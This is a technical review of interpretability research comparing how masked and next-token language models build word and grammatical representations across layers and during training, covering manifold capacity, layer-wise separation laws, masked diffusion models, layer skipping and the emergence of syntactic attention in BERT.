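The team also used CCG supertags, grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with. The verb in "Dogs chase cats" has the tag (S\NP)/NP, meaning that it takes a noun phrase on its right and then one on its left to make a sentence. A supertag can be split into a left part, about the preceding words, and a right part, about the following words. In the next-token model, the nearest hidden states at first shared the left part increasingly often. In later layers, they shared it less often and the right part more often. In the masked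 model, the nearest hidden states shared the whole tag less often in the higher layers.

Syntax and neighbouring words thus shape the masked model's hidden states most strongly below the top layers. The top layers may still contain as much of this information, because a hidden state's nearest neighbours depend on whatever varies most, as in the earlier example with "call" and "meet".

### Recovered tokens and falling capacity

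Token reconstruction seems to conflict with the steep fall in word capacity at BERT's visible positions. If the identity of a visible word returns in the top layers, single-word classes should become easier to separate there. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* treats the two results as consistent and compares the fall in capacity to the fall in mutual information with the input. The comparison fits the context-encoding stage but leaves out the recovery of word identity in the top layers.

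Part of the conflict comes from the measures. Clustering and nearest-neighbour measures depend on whether the points around a hidden state belong to the same word, while capacity depends on the whole cloud of points. Suppose two uses of word A sit at each of the points 0, 4 and 8 on a line, and two uses of word B at each of 2, 6 and 10. Each use's nearest neighbour is the same word, and six clusters identify the word perfectly, so the estimated information is the full 1 bit. With only three clusters, each would contain as many As as Bs, and the estimate would drop to zero. No single cut-off separates A from B, and the best one gets 8 of the 12 uses right. Since the 2019 study had on average ten clusters for each token, a word could spread over several regions without lowering the estimate. The same spread would raise the word's radius and dimension and lower its capacity.

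The networks also differ in that BERT has twice as many layers, a different training text and next-sentence prediction as a second task. Next-sentence prediction cannot be the whole explanation, because capacity also fell with depth in RoBERTa, which was trained without it. Still, Ethayarajh's similarity measurements on BERT show no clear recovery of word identity either.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether a hidden state in the 12-layer BERT can still be matched to its own input token. For each hidden state, they looked for the closest input vector among the tokens of the same input, which had 58 tokens on average. The closest vector was usually the right one up to layer 4, but the success rate then fell steadily. When they first trained a linear map from hidden states back to input vectors, the closest vector was the right one 93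 per cent of the time even at the last layer. They also estimated from gradients that a token's own input accounted for a median of only 30.6 per cent of its hidden state after the first layer and 10.7 per cent after the last.

A linear rule can thus recover most tokens from BERT's last layer even though context dominates the hidden states, much as a probe can find tags in clouds with low capacity. But this test is easier than separating 80 words across the whole corpus, because the correct token only has to be a better match than the other tokens in the same input. Even with the trained map, success declined gradually with depth.

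The difference in measures explains how identity can recover locally while capacity falls, but reconstruction could also be stronger in the six-layer network than in BERT. Running each team's measure on the other's network would show whether it is, but neither the 2019 nor the 2020 team did this. The late drop in BERT's part-of-speech capacity for words with several tags does fit a reconstruction stage.

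### The hypothesis about pretraining

Voita and colleagues used their findings to suggest why masked models had been a better starting point for other tasks than next-token models. In the top layers of a next-token model, they argue, neither side of the sentence is well represented, because the network has discarded much of the information about the current token and the past and has no access to the future. A masked model has access to both sides and recovers the token by its final layer. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by transferring their networks to another task.

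Later evidence weakens the first half of the argument. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and nearby ones from each layer of Llama-2-7b, a next-token model. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy fell sharply for the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, such as "northeastern". Accuracy on other tokens did not fall this way, and results for Llama-3-8b were similar. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the network replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. If so, the model drops details about tokens selectively, and the replacement may be more useful for another task than the pieces were.

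The second half concerns the direction of attention more than the masked objective. In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) returned to the information bottleneck and estimated that bidirectional models keep more information about both the input and the labels of a task. Their theorem treats a bidirectional representation as a left-to-right one with a right-to-left one attached, so it can hardly contain less information than the left-to-right one alone. They also fine-tuned and compared existing models, such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, which differ in training text and design. The results favour seeing both sides of a sentence, but they cannot show that masking causes the advantage.

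The translation model poses a bigger problem for the hypothesis. It also saw the whole sentence, and it kept most of the information about each token without any masking. If those two properties made pretraining work, a translation encoder should do well too, but the study did not test this. The hypothesis also concerns the top layer, whereas a user can take representations from a lower layer of a next-token model, where more information about the current token remains. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues and *Seq vs Seq* (2025) later compared masked and next-token models on real tasks under matched training conditions.

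## How masked and next-token models divide the work among their layers

A network can improve its prediction by a similar amount at every layer, or a few layers can account for most of the improvement. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su have proposed that trained networks tend towards equal improvement at each layer, first in image classifiers and then in next-token language models. BERT fits the pattern badly in both cases. In a 2026 comparison of much larger models, which used a different measure, a model trained to fill in masked text changed its hidden states very little in its early layers.

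### Equal shares in image classifiers

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, compared the spread of points within each class with the distances between the class averages. Suppose a layer puts out $n$ points, of which $n_k$ belong to class $k$. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the average of class $k$ and $\bar{x}$ the average of all points. Then

$$
SS_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}(x_{ki}-\bar{x}_k)(x_{ki}-\bar{x}_k)^\top
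\qquad
SS_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} n_k(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})^\top
$$

and the measure is $D = \operatorname{Tr}(SS_w\,SS_b^{+})$. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because the class averages span only a few directions. In one dimension, $D$ is simply the variance within the classes divided by the variance of the class averages. Two equally large classes centred on −2 and 2, each with a variance of 4, give $D=1$. If a layer halves the variance within the classes, $D$ falls to 0.5.

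He and Su found that each layer multiplies $D$ by about the same factor:

$$
D_\ell \approx \rho^{\ell} D_0
$$

In a 20-layer network that classifies small images of clothing, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halves every 3.45 layers and falls to about 2 per cent of its starting value after 19 layers. The training loss applies only at the final layer and does not require $D$ to shrink by the same factor at every layer.

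In the 20-layer network, however, the pattern emerged only after about 100 passes through the training data, and it was unclear without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output. He and Su also trained each network at several learning rates and kept the run that fitted the law best. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) explains why such choices matter. In a strongly nonlinear network trained with little noise, the deep layers do most of the separating. A higher learning rate, more dropout or smaller batches increase the noise, which shifts more of the separating to the shallow layers. The layers therefore contribute equally only when nonlinearity and noise are balanced.

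He and Su also fine-tuned BERT's base model on 1,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative, and computed $D$ at each layer from the start token and from the average of all tokens. $D$ did not shrink at a constant rate in either case. They suggest this is because BERT's layers learn features of tokens rather than of whole sentences. The change of task may also play a part, since BERT learned most of its weights for one task before a short period of training on another. When they froze ten layers of a pretrained image network and trained five new ones on top, $D$ shrank at a constant rate across the new layers, but the overall result looked quite different from a 15-layer network trained from scratch.

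### Equal shares in next-token models

In a next-token model the natural classes are the possible next tokens, and there are usually more of these than a hidden state has dimensions. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, therefore used a different measure. Every token has a number, its place in the model's vocabulary list. For each layer they fitted a linear regression $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$ that predicts the next token's number $y$ from the current hidden state $h$. The prediction residual is the share of the variation in $y$ that the regression fails to explain:

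$$
\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}
$$

It is 1 when the hidden states are no help and 0 when the regression is always exactly right. The proposed law is

$$
\mathrm{PR}_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1
$$

so each layer removes the same fraction of what the layer below left unexplained. For GPT-1, which has 12 layers, $\rho$ is about 0.993. Between the first and the last layer there are eleven steps, and $0.993^{11} \approx 0.926$, so the whole stack removes only about 7 per cent of the first layer's residual. At that rate, halving it would take about 99 layers.

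The pattern appeared in GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral, Microsoft's phi models and two designs that don't use standard attention, RWKV and Mamba. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions barely changed the pattern. In Pythia, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training, the pattern was visible after about 8,000 of 143,000 steps, whereas before training the residual could rise with depth. Larger models tended to have a factor closer to 1, so each layer reduced the residual by a smaller proportion, but the total reduction was greater.

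BERT and RoBERTa did not follow the law when the regression had to predict the next token, a task neither model was trained to do. He and Su then hid 15 per cent of the tokens using BERT's masking recipe and had the regression predict the numbers of the correct tokens. The residual then shrank roughly as the law predicts, though with noise. T5, a Google model trained to restore missing stretches of text, did not follow the law even on its training task. He and Su suspect that its two-part design, in which a second network writes the answer, contributes to this.

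They attribute the noise in BERT to the masking recipe. This is plausible because the selected positions hold a mix of [MASK] symbols, original tokens and random tokens, and a single regression over all three groups combines trends that can run in opposite directions. Fitting the [MASK] positions alone would show whether they follow the law more closely.

He and Su suggest that the result may support the superiority of next-token prediction, arguing that more natural training tasks produce the law. But a network that divides its work evenly need not have more useful features. The best evidence that the two are linked comes from their image experiments, where a network that followed the data-separation law scored 23.85 per cent on test images and one that followed it less closely scored 19.67. The second network was trained in two stages, with half its layers frozen in each, so this unusual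 procedure could explain both its poorer fit to the law and its lower score.

### What a fit to vocabulary numbers means

The regression treats vocabulary numbers as quantities, as if token 5,000 lay halfway between tokens 4,000 and 6,000. Suppose a layer's hidden state reveals only whether the next word is a function word ("the" or "of") or a noun ("clock" or "watch"), and the four words are equally common. The numbers here are invented.

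| | Original numbering | Shuffled numbering |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 |
| of | 2 | 101 |
| clock | 101 | 2 |
| watch | 102 | 102 |
| Prediction residual | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The hidden states are identical in both columns and contain one of the two bits needed to identify the word. In the first column, the regression predicts 1.5 or 101.5, which is always close to the correct value. In the second, its best predictions are 51 and 52, which are nearly useless. A low residual therefore does not guarantee accurate prediction, and hidden states can be informative even when the residual is high.

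Most of these models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces, so pieces joined early tend to be common and have low numbers. Part of the fall in the residual may therefore come from hidden states that better indicate whether the token to be predicted is common or rare.

He and Su tested this by shuffling the vocabulary. The residual still fell with depth, but the equal steps became much less clear. They also computed $D$, the measure from their image work, on the language models, and it too declined without following a clear law. The decline is more informative than the constant factor because it does not depend on the order of the vocabulary. With a shuffled vocabulary, the test resembles manifold capacity, since both depend on whether a linear rule can recover arbitrary labels given to the classes (a number for each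 token in He and Su's test, plus or minus in manifold capacity).

The choice of text also favours the law. He and Su tried eight collections and, unless stated otherwise, reported the one with the strongest correlation between depth and the logarithm of the residual. With an unsuitable collection, the steps were not clearly equal.

Even the correlations, which ran from about −0.98 to nearly −1, are weaker evidence of equal shares than they look. If each of the first five steps in a 12-layer network lowered the logarithm of the residual by one unit, and each of the next six lowered it by two, the correlation would still be −0.987.

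The regression is also scored on the tokens it was fitted to, which makes the fit look better than it is. For Mistral 7B, which has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, He and Su used 200 passages of at most 512 tokens, or at most 102,400 points. A regression of that size would explain at least 4 per cent of the variation in pure noise. This affects every layer about equally, so it does not cause the decline, but it makes the size of the residuals hard to trust.

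### Phases in next-token models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, avoid the arbitrary target by reading each layer through the model's own output step. For each layer they train a correction

$$
\tilde{h}_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell
$$

so that the output step, applied to $\tilde{h}_\ell$, comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The directions on which $A_\ell$ acts most strongly show where the layer holds information about the next token. The team then measured how much these directions changed from one layer to the next in eight models of the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion weights.

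The similarity between neighbouring layers rose, levelled off and fell, and the team uses this pattern to divide the model's depth into three phases, which cover on average 20, 59 and 21 per cent of it. In the first phase, candidate tokens appear. The model's final choice is already the leading candidate at about 20 per cent of positions, and at 35 per cent by the end of the phase. The middle phase narrows the candidates down, and the last phase converts the chosen token into the form that the output step uses. Deeper models have a longer middle phase, but their first and last phases are only slightly longer.

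The three phases are hard to reconcile with the idea that all layers do the same job, but both results can hold. The accuracy of the corrected predictions changed continuously across all three phases, so each layer may contribute to the prediction, though in different ways. The number of phases also depends partly on the method, which places two breakpoints in a curve that rises and falls. The study includes no masked model, so it cannot show whether the phases are specific to next-token prediction.

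### Masked diffusion models

BERT was not built to write text, but a masked model can write if it learns to fill in texts with any number of gaps. Masked diffusion models do this. During training, the program picks a masking rate $s$ at random for each text, replaces roughly that fraction of the tokens with [MASK], and has the network predict them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the loss as a weighted integral over masking rates, in general form

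$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = \int_0^1 w(s)\,\ell(s,x)\,ds
$$

where $\ell(s,x)$ is the average loss per hidden token at rate $s$ and $w(s)$ is a weight. Apart from its random and unchanged tokens, BERT is the case with all the weight at $s=0.15$.

To write, the model starts from a row of [MASK] symbols, predicts all of them, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats the process with the kept tokens visible. To write "The old clock stopped at noon", it might first keep "The" and "at", then "clock" and "noon", and finally "old" and "stopped". Every step uses the text on both sides. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, a survey by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), reports that these models match or come close to next-token models trained at a similar scale, and that they can write faster because they fill in several tokens at once.

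### Early layers that change little

Masked diffusion makes it possible to compare the two objectives in large models that both write text. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, chose three:

- LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, trained from scratch
- Qwen2.5, a next-token model with 7 billion weights and 28 layers
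- Dream-7B, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and then trained as a masked diffusion model

The team computed the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states at neighbouring layers. A similarity of 1 means a layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged.

In LLaDA, similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then declined from layer 14 and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and its similarity was lower as early as layers 2 to 6. Dream-7B's similarities were close to Qwen2.5's at almost every depth, although its later training used the same kind of objective as LLaDA's.

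In LLaDA's first 16 layers, the hidden states of adjacent tokens also had a similarity above 0.9, while in the other two models they changed considerably from one token to the next throughout the network. LLaDA's generated text starts as identical [MASK] symbols, which would make adjacent tokens look alike in the early layers, but this cannot fully explain the difference because Dream-7B also starts from [MASK] symbols.

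### Skipping layers

If the early layers of LLaDA change little, it should be possible to skip some of them. Goel and colleagues ranked the layers by how similar each one's output was to its input, and skipped those with the highest similarity, never skipping two neighbouring layers. A skipped layer passes its input on unchanged. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of Python programming tasks. The table shows the average share of the original score that each model kept.

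| Layers skipped | LLaDA, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Dream-7B, instruction-tuned | Dream-7B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

Values above 100 reflect sampling noise. With six layers removed, LLaDA's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 0.79 to 0.74, and Qwen2.5's fell from 0.62 to 0.04. Six layers make up 19 per cent of LLaDA and 21 per cent of Qwen2.5, so the difference in depth explains little of the gap between them.

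The base version of Dream-7B held up better than Qwen2.5 with four and six layers missing, which Goel and colleagues took as a sign that diffusion training had partly reorganised the network. But the instruction-tuned version, which is a closer match to the Qwen2.5 model tested, did worse than Qwen2.5 with four layers missing and about equally badly with six. The evidence is stronger that next-token training has lasting effects, since later training on unmasking did not give Dream-7B anything like LLaDA's tolerance for missing layers.

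Generating text by diffusion does not by itself protect a model from the loss of a layer, since Dream-7B generates text in the same way as LLaDA and still collapsed. The procedure was a possible explanation for why a missing layer might do less damage in LLaDA, because a diffusion model revisits the unfilled positions many times before it settles a token, whereas a next-token model commits to each token after a single pass.

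Despite the plateau, the first 13 layers may together change a vector substantially. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees, and twelve successive turns of that size in unrelated directions give an overall cosine of $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$, a turn of 57 degrees. The skipping results fit this. When the team skipped eight layers of LLaDA and allowed adjacent layers to be skipped together, the model kept 40 per cent of its school mathematics score, down from 94, and 8 per cent of its score on one of the programming sets, down from 60.

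### Similar layers and separable classes

Small changes in direction can make a large difference to separability. Suppose that at one layer the hidden states of all nouns and all verbs are $(10, 0)$, so no classifier can separate them. The next layer moves the nouns to $(10, 1)$ and the verbs to $(10, -1)$. A flat boundary now separates the classes, yet the cosine similarity between each token's old and new hidden states is $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$, because the large first coordinate that all tokens share dominates the cosine. Hidden states in trained language models often share such a component. Goel and colleagues' layer comparison, unlike Ethayarajh's measure, does not correct for it, so their study doesn't show at which layers of LLaDA grammatical classes become separable. They describe cosine similarity as a first-order probe that does not measure the information in a hidden state.

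The comparison between objectives is also limited because LLaDA and Qwen2.5 differ in developer, training text and size as well as objective. LLaDA was the only diffusion model of this size trained from scratch that Goel and colleagues considered comparable. Comparing it with Dream-7B shows that the starting weights matter, but cannot separate the effect of the unmasking objective from the effects of the rest of LLaDA's training.

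Results from BERT are a reason to doubt that the early plateau is a general feature of masked training. The 2021 analysis of mixing ratios in BERT found that its earlier layers drew more on other tokens than its later layers did, roughly the reverse of what would be expected if the early layers were the redundant ones. But the two studies measured different things, and BERT is far smaller than LLaDA and was trained at a single masking rate. Applying the cosine measure and the skipping test to BERT, or the mixing ratio to LLaDA, would show whether the models really differ.

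## When grammatical structure appears during BERT's training

At masked positions, capacity falls with depth in an untrained copy of BERT but rises with depth in the trained network, so the trend must reverse during training. Researchers look for such changes by saving copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training and running the same tests on each. They measure training time in steps, each of which is one update of the weights after a batch of text.

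### What RoBERTa learns first

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, trained RoBERTa-base for one million steps on a corpus of 46 billion tokens and tested 62 checkpoints. For some tests they fitted linear probes, taken from the 2019 study by Nelson Liu's team, to a learned mixture of the frozen layers. For the others they compared the probabilities that RoBERTa gave to words or sentences, without a probe. One of these is BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests made of sentence pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher score.

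| Ability | Test | Steps to reach 97% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, phrases, names, syntactic links | linear probes | about 200,000 |
| Telling correct from incorrect sentences | BLiMP | about 360,000 |
| Facts and common sense | filling blanks, comparing sentences | over 500,000 on most tests |
| Reasoning | choosing a word for a blank | many tests showed no lasting gain |

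RoBERTa did no better than guessing on a reasoning test about the sizes of objects. On a reasoning test about "always" and "never", it scored best before training began.

A threshold of 97 per cent of peak score favours abilities that start high. A probe that scores 85 on an untrained network and peaks at 97 passes the threshold at 94.1, after three quarters of its gain, whereas one that starts at zero must make 97 per cent of its gain. This exaggerates how far the linguistic probes lead the factual ones. But the order was the same when the team trained on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, and on corpora of 4 to 36 gigabytes.

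The team also fine-tuned 14 checkpoints on other tasks. Scores for judging whether a sentence is grammatical came within 3 per cent of their best after 160,000 steps of pretraining, and scores for film-review sentiment did so after about 320,000. The model needed more pretraining for a test of pronouns that depend on common sense than for any of the probes. A checkpoint with good grammatical features can therefore be ready for some tasks but not yet for others.

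### Attention heads that follow syntax

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examines BERT's attention step. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object.

To measure this specialisation, the team took each head's strongest link as its guess. For word $i$, the head's guess is

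$$
f(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j} \, \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji})
$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight between words $i$ and $j$ in one direction and $\alpha_{ji}$ the weight in the other. In "The cat chased a grey mouse", a head for adjectives should link "grey" to "mouse". The team picked the most accurate head for each relation and counted how often its guess was the word's true parent in the syntax tree. No classifier needs training, but a head that always attends to the next word would also do well on some relations.

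The model's ability to judge grammar was measured with BLiMP. A masked model has no single probability for a sentence, so each sentence's score was the sum of the log probabilities of the correct tokens, with one token masked at a time.

In three runs with different random seeds, the training loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention score jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score began to rise sharply shortly afterwards.

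This order suggests that syntactic attention makes the grammatical ability possible, but something else could cause both. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the two scores across 25 fully trained BERTs that differed only in their random seed.

### Suppressing the specialisation

They then changed the training itself. For each word $x_i$ and each word $x_j$ that depends on it in the syntax tree, they added a term to the loss:

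$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)
$$

Here $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the sum, over both directions, of the largest attention weight that any head gives the pair. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the syntax trees. The table shows averages over three seeds. The team fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Random guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

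| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Syntactic attention penalised | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

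With the penalty on throughout training, neither the attention score nor the BLiMP score showed a clear jump. The penalised model also had a higher loss, but this alone probably does not explain the missing BLiMP jump, since the rewarded model had the highest loss of all and still matched ordinary BERT on grammar. The reward did not clearly raise the grammar score, so more syntactic attention than BERT develops by itself seems to add little.

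The penalised model still scored well above chance, so syntactic attention is necessary for only part of the ability. The experiment also does not show whether the specialised heads matter or only the information they carry. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, and the penalty pushed attention away from nearby words in general. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate the effect of suppressing syntactic attention from that of suppressing attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be a structure closely associated with syntactic attention.

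When the penalty was lifted after 3,000 steps of suppression, the jump in syntactic attention came earlier and was larger than in ordinary training. The model had a slight advantage in loss at 100,000 steps, but this had disappeared by 300,000. When the penalty was lifted only after long suppression, the jump never came.

Lifting the penalty around step 6,000, when the suppressed model's loss began to fall steeply, led to worse loss, GLUE and BLiMP results at 100,000 steps than lifting it earlier or later. The suppressed model's predictions improved first when it could see a long stretch of context, so the team suggests that it learns to use distant words in place of local syntax.

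This is the closest thing to a causal test of how grammar arises in a masked model, but Chen and colleagues measured attention patterns and judgements about sentences. They did not measure whether nouns and verbs became less separable in the penalised model's hidden states.

### How grammatical information moves

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed hidden states at ordinary visible tokens over training. They used MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT retrainings, five of which have checkpoints between 20,000 and two million steps. For each of nine tasks, they fitted a linear probe to a learned mixture of layers. Many probe scores were already close to their final values at step 20,000, so the team reran the early part of training from the same five starting points and saved 29 more checkpoints.

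Scores rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, within the first 0.5 per cent of training. Scores for parts of speech passed 90 per cent of their final value in that window, though even the untrained networks scored above 60 on this task. Scores for syntactic links levelled off at around 100,000 steps, and those for sentiment and inference between sentences improved again after that. Nouns kept improving after the other parts of speech had settled, as expected of an open class, which gains from each new word in the training text.

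The weights of a linear probe also show which directions in the hidden state carry the information. The team compared these directions across checkpoints. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of two probes, then the angles between the two subspaces are

$$
\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)
$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product. The angle is 0° for identical directions and 90° for perpendicular ones. If nouns and verbs differ along $(1,0)$ at one checkpoint and along $(1,1)$ at the next, the angle is 45°, although a probe fitted at each checkpoint may score equally well on both.

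Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the directions turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next, and by 5° to 20° at the end of training. The directions kept turning and the description length of the part-of-speech tags kept shrinking after the scores had settled. At the same step, the directions in runs from different random starting points differed by more than 80°. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take this as a sign that starting conditions matter more than small differences in the data. But the coordinates of separately initialised networks don't correspond to each other, so two networks could arrange parts of speech in the same way and still be almost perpendicular by this measure.

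The information also moved between layers. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the probes for all nine tasks drew mainly on the lower half of the network. Their centre of gravity then climbed until about step 10,000. The tasks separated later, up to about step 500,000, with topic moving down, syntax settling in the middle, and sentiment and inference moving up. The order of tasks that Tenney and colleagues found in the finished BERT therefore appeared long after the model had learned most of the information. The centre of gravity is an imperfect measure of depth, and the study is correlational.

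### Is the jump real?

Chen and colleagues located each jump with a formula that finds the sharpest upward bend in a curve $f$ over an interval $\Delta$:

$$
\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \; [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]
$$

The formula gives a breakpoint for any curve, abrupt or gradual. For five successive checkpoints, it places the break at the third whether the scores are 10, 12, 14, 40 and 45 or 10, 11, 13, 17 and 21. The reader has to look at the shape of the curve to tell whether the change is sudden.

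Accuracy can jump even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because it counts only whether the right answer ranks first. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced both scores with continuous ones, the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the correct sentence, and the jumps remained. The jumps also remained when they measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps. The learning rate had stopped rising at step 10,000, well before the jumps.

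The spacing of checkpoints is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps after the early phase and smoothed their curves, so a change that lasts 10,000 steps could fall between two measurements. MultiBERTs has no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, by which time syntactic attention has levelled off. Because of this gap, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) could not test for a sharp early phase in masked models. Chen's team had fewer checkpoints around the jump than at the start of training, and concedes that changes that look simultaneous may have happened one after another.

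The dense early checkpoints of *Subspace Chronicles* show a rise spread over thousands of steps. The rise looks like a vertical line on a linear axis running to two million steps, but like a slope on a logarithmic axis. The evidence therefore supports a short period of fast learning better than a single jump. The timing depends on the training set-up, since the attention score levelled off earlier in MultiBERTs than in Chen's runs. Chen and colleagues add that other optimiser settings might remove the jumps.

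Averaging can also hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss into parts for groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that were hidden in the smooth total loss. BLiMP averages can likewise hide changes on individual tests. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) plots a GPT-2 model's accuracy on all 67 tests. On one of them, about what "himself" can refer to, accuracy rose early in training and then gradually fell well below chance.

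### Next-token models over training

Next-token models also learn grammatical structure early in training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same kind of probe to 50 such models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Scores began to rise at around step 1,000 and were mostly stable by step 10,000, almost the same step numbers as in BERT. But each step processed about two million tokens, some 16 times as many as a BERT batch can hold, and each model trained for only 143,000 steps, so comparing step numbers does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

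The order of learning is similar too. *CxMP* (2026) found that two sizes of OLMo 2 improved at grammatical judgements early in training and at understanding the meanings of constructions later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that the features a next-token model uses for agreement first respond to particular tokens and later to broader categories, such as plural nouns that name jobs.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of a next-token model with a billion weights. Accuracy on pairs like "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are" was below 2 per cent at step 512 and 99 per cent at step 2,000. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both sentences right. The early model always preferred the singular verb, so its score was near zero even though it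 got half the sentences right.

After step 2,000 the score changed little, but different components came to produce it. Two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number at first, and a different head had replaced them by step 18,000. By the end, that head and 18 neurons accounted for most of the effect. If BERT changes in this way, the heads that specialise during its early jump may not be the ones it relies on later.

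Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much next-token pretraining teaches a model about who did what to whom. They trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million weights in their layers, and had each one mark the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. The largest model's F1 score was 26.1 with random layers, 44.7 with frozen pretrained layers and 65.8 after fine-tuning. The frozen version could still adjust its word vectors. When the researchers froze nearly all of those too, the advantage of pretrained layers over random ones shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6, and in the two smallest models it was no longer significant.

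They also probed every layer at every fifth pass through the training data. Scores levelled off within the first 10 to 20 passes. Five passes of the largest model take about 78,000 steps, so these measurements were too far apart to detect a change like the one in BERT.

### Separability during masked pretraining

No study appears to have tracked manifold capacity during masked pretraining. *Subspace Chronicles* comes closest because its probes are linear, but it mixes the layers and covers only visible tokens. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* tracks capacity over time only during fine-tuning.

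The missing experiment would measure capacity layer by layer at [MASK] and visible positions, using the checkpoints that Müller-Eberstein's team saved before step 20,000. At [MASK], capacity for individual words should rise as the loss falls, because correct predictions require separable words. Checking whether capacity for parts of speech rises at the same time or earlier would help show whether grammatical classes are a by-product of predicting words. Repeating the measurement on Chen's penalised models would test whether syntactic attention contributes to separability.

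## Why predicting hidden words should make classes separable

At masked positions, BERT's capacity for word classes rises with depth, although training never supplies the classes. Several groups have tried to prove that something like this has to happen. They start from a model that predicts hidden words as well as possible and derive what a linear rule could extract from it. The proofs make different assumptions about text, and most of the doubts concern those assumptions.

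### What the output layer requires

The simplest argument, which already accounted for individual words at [MASK], needs only the last step of the network. The output layer is linear, so a model that usually predicts the missing word correctly must largely separate words linearly in the layer's input vector $z$. The layer's score for word $v$ is $E_v \cdot z + b_v$, where the output vector $E_v$ and the offset $b_v$ are trained weights. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) write the predictions of BERT and GPT in essentially this form in *Look Ahead or Look Around?*. The boundary between "clock" and "spoon" is the flat surface where their scores are equal.

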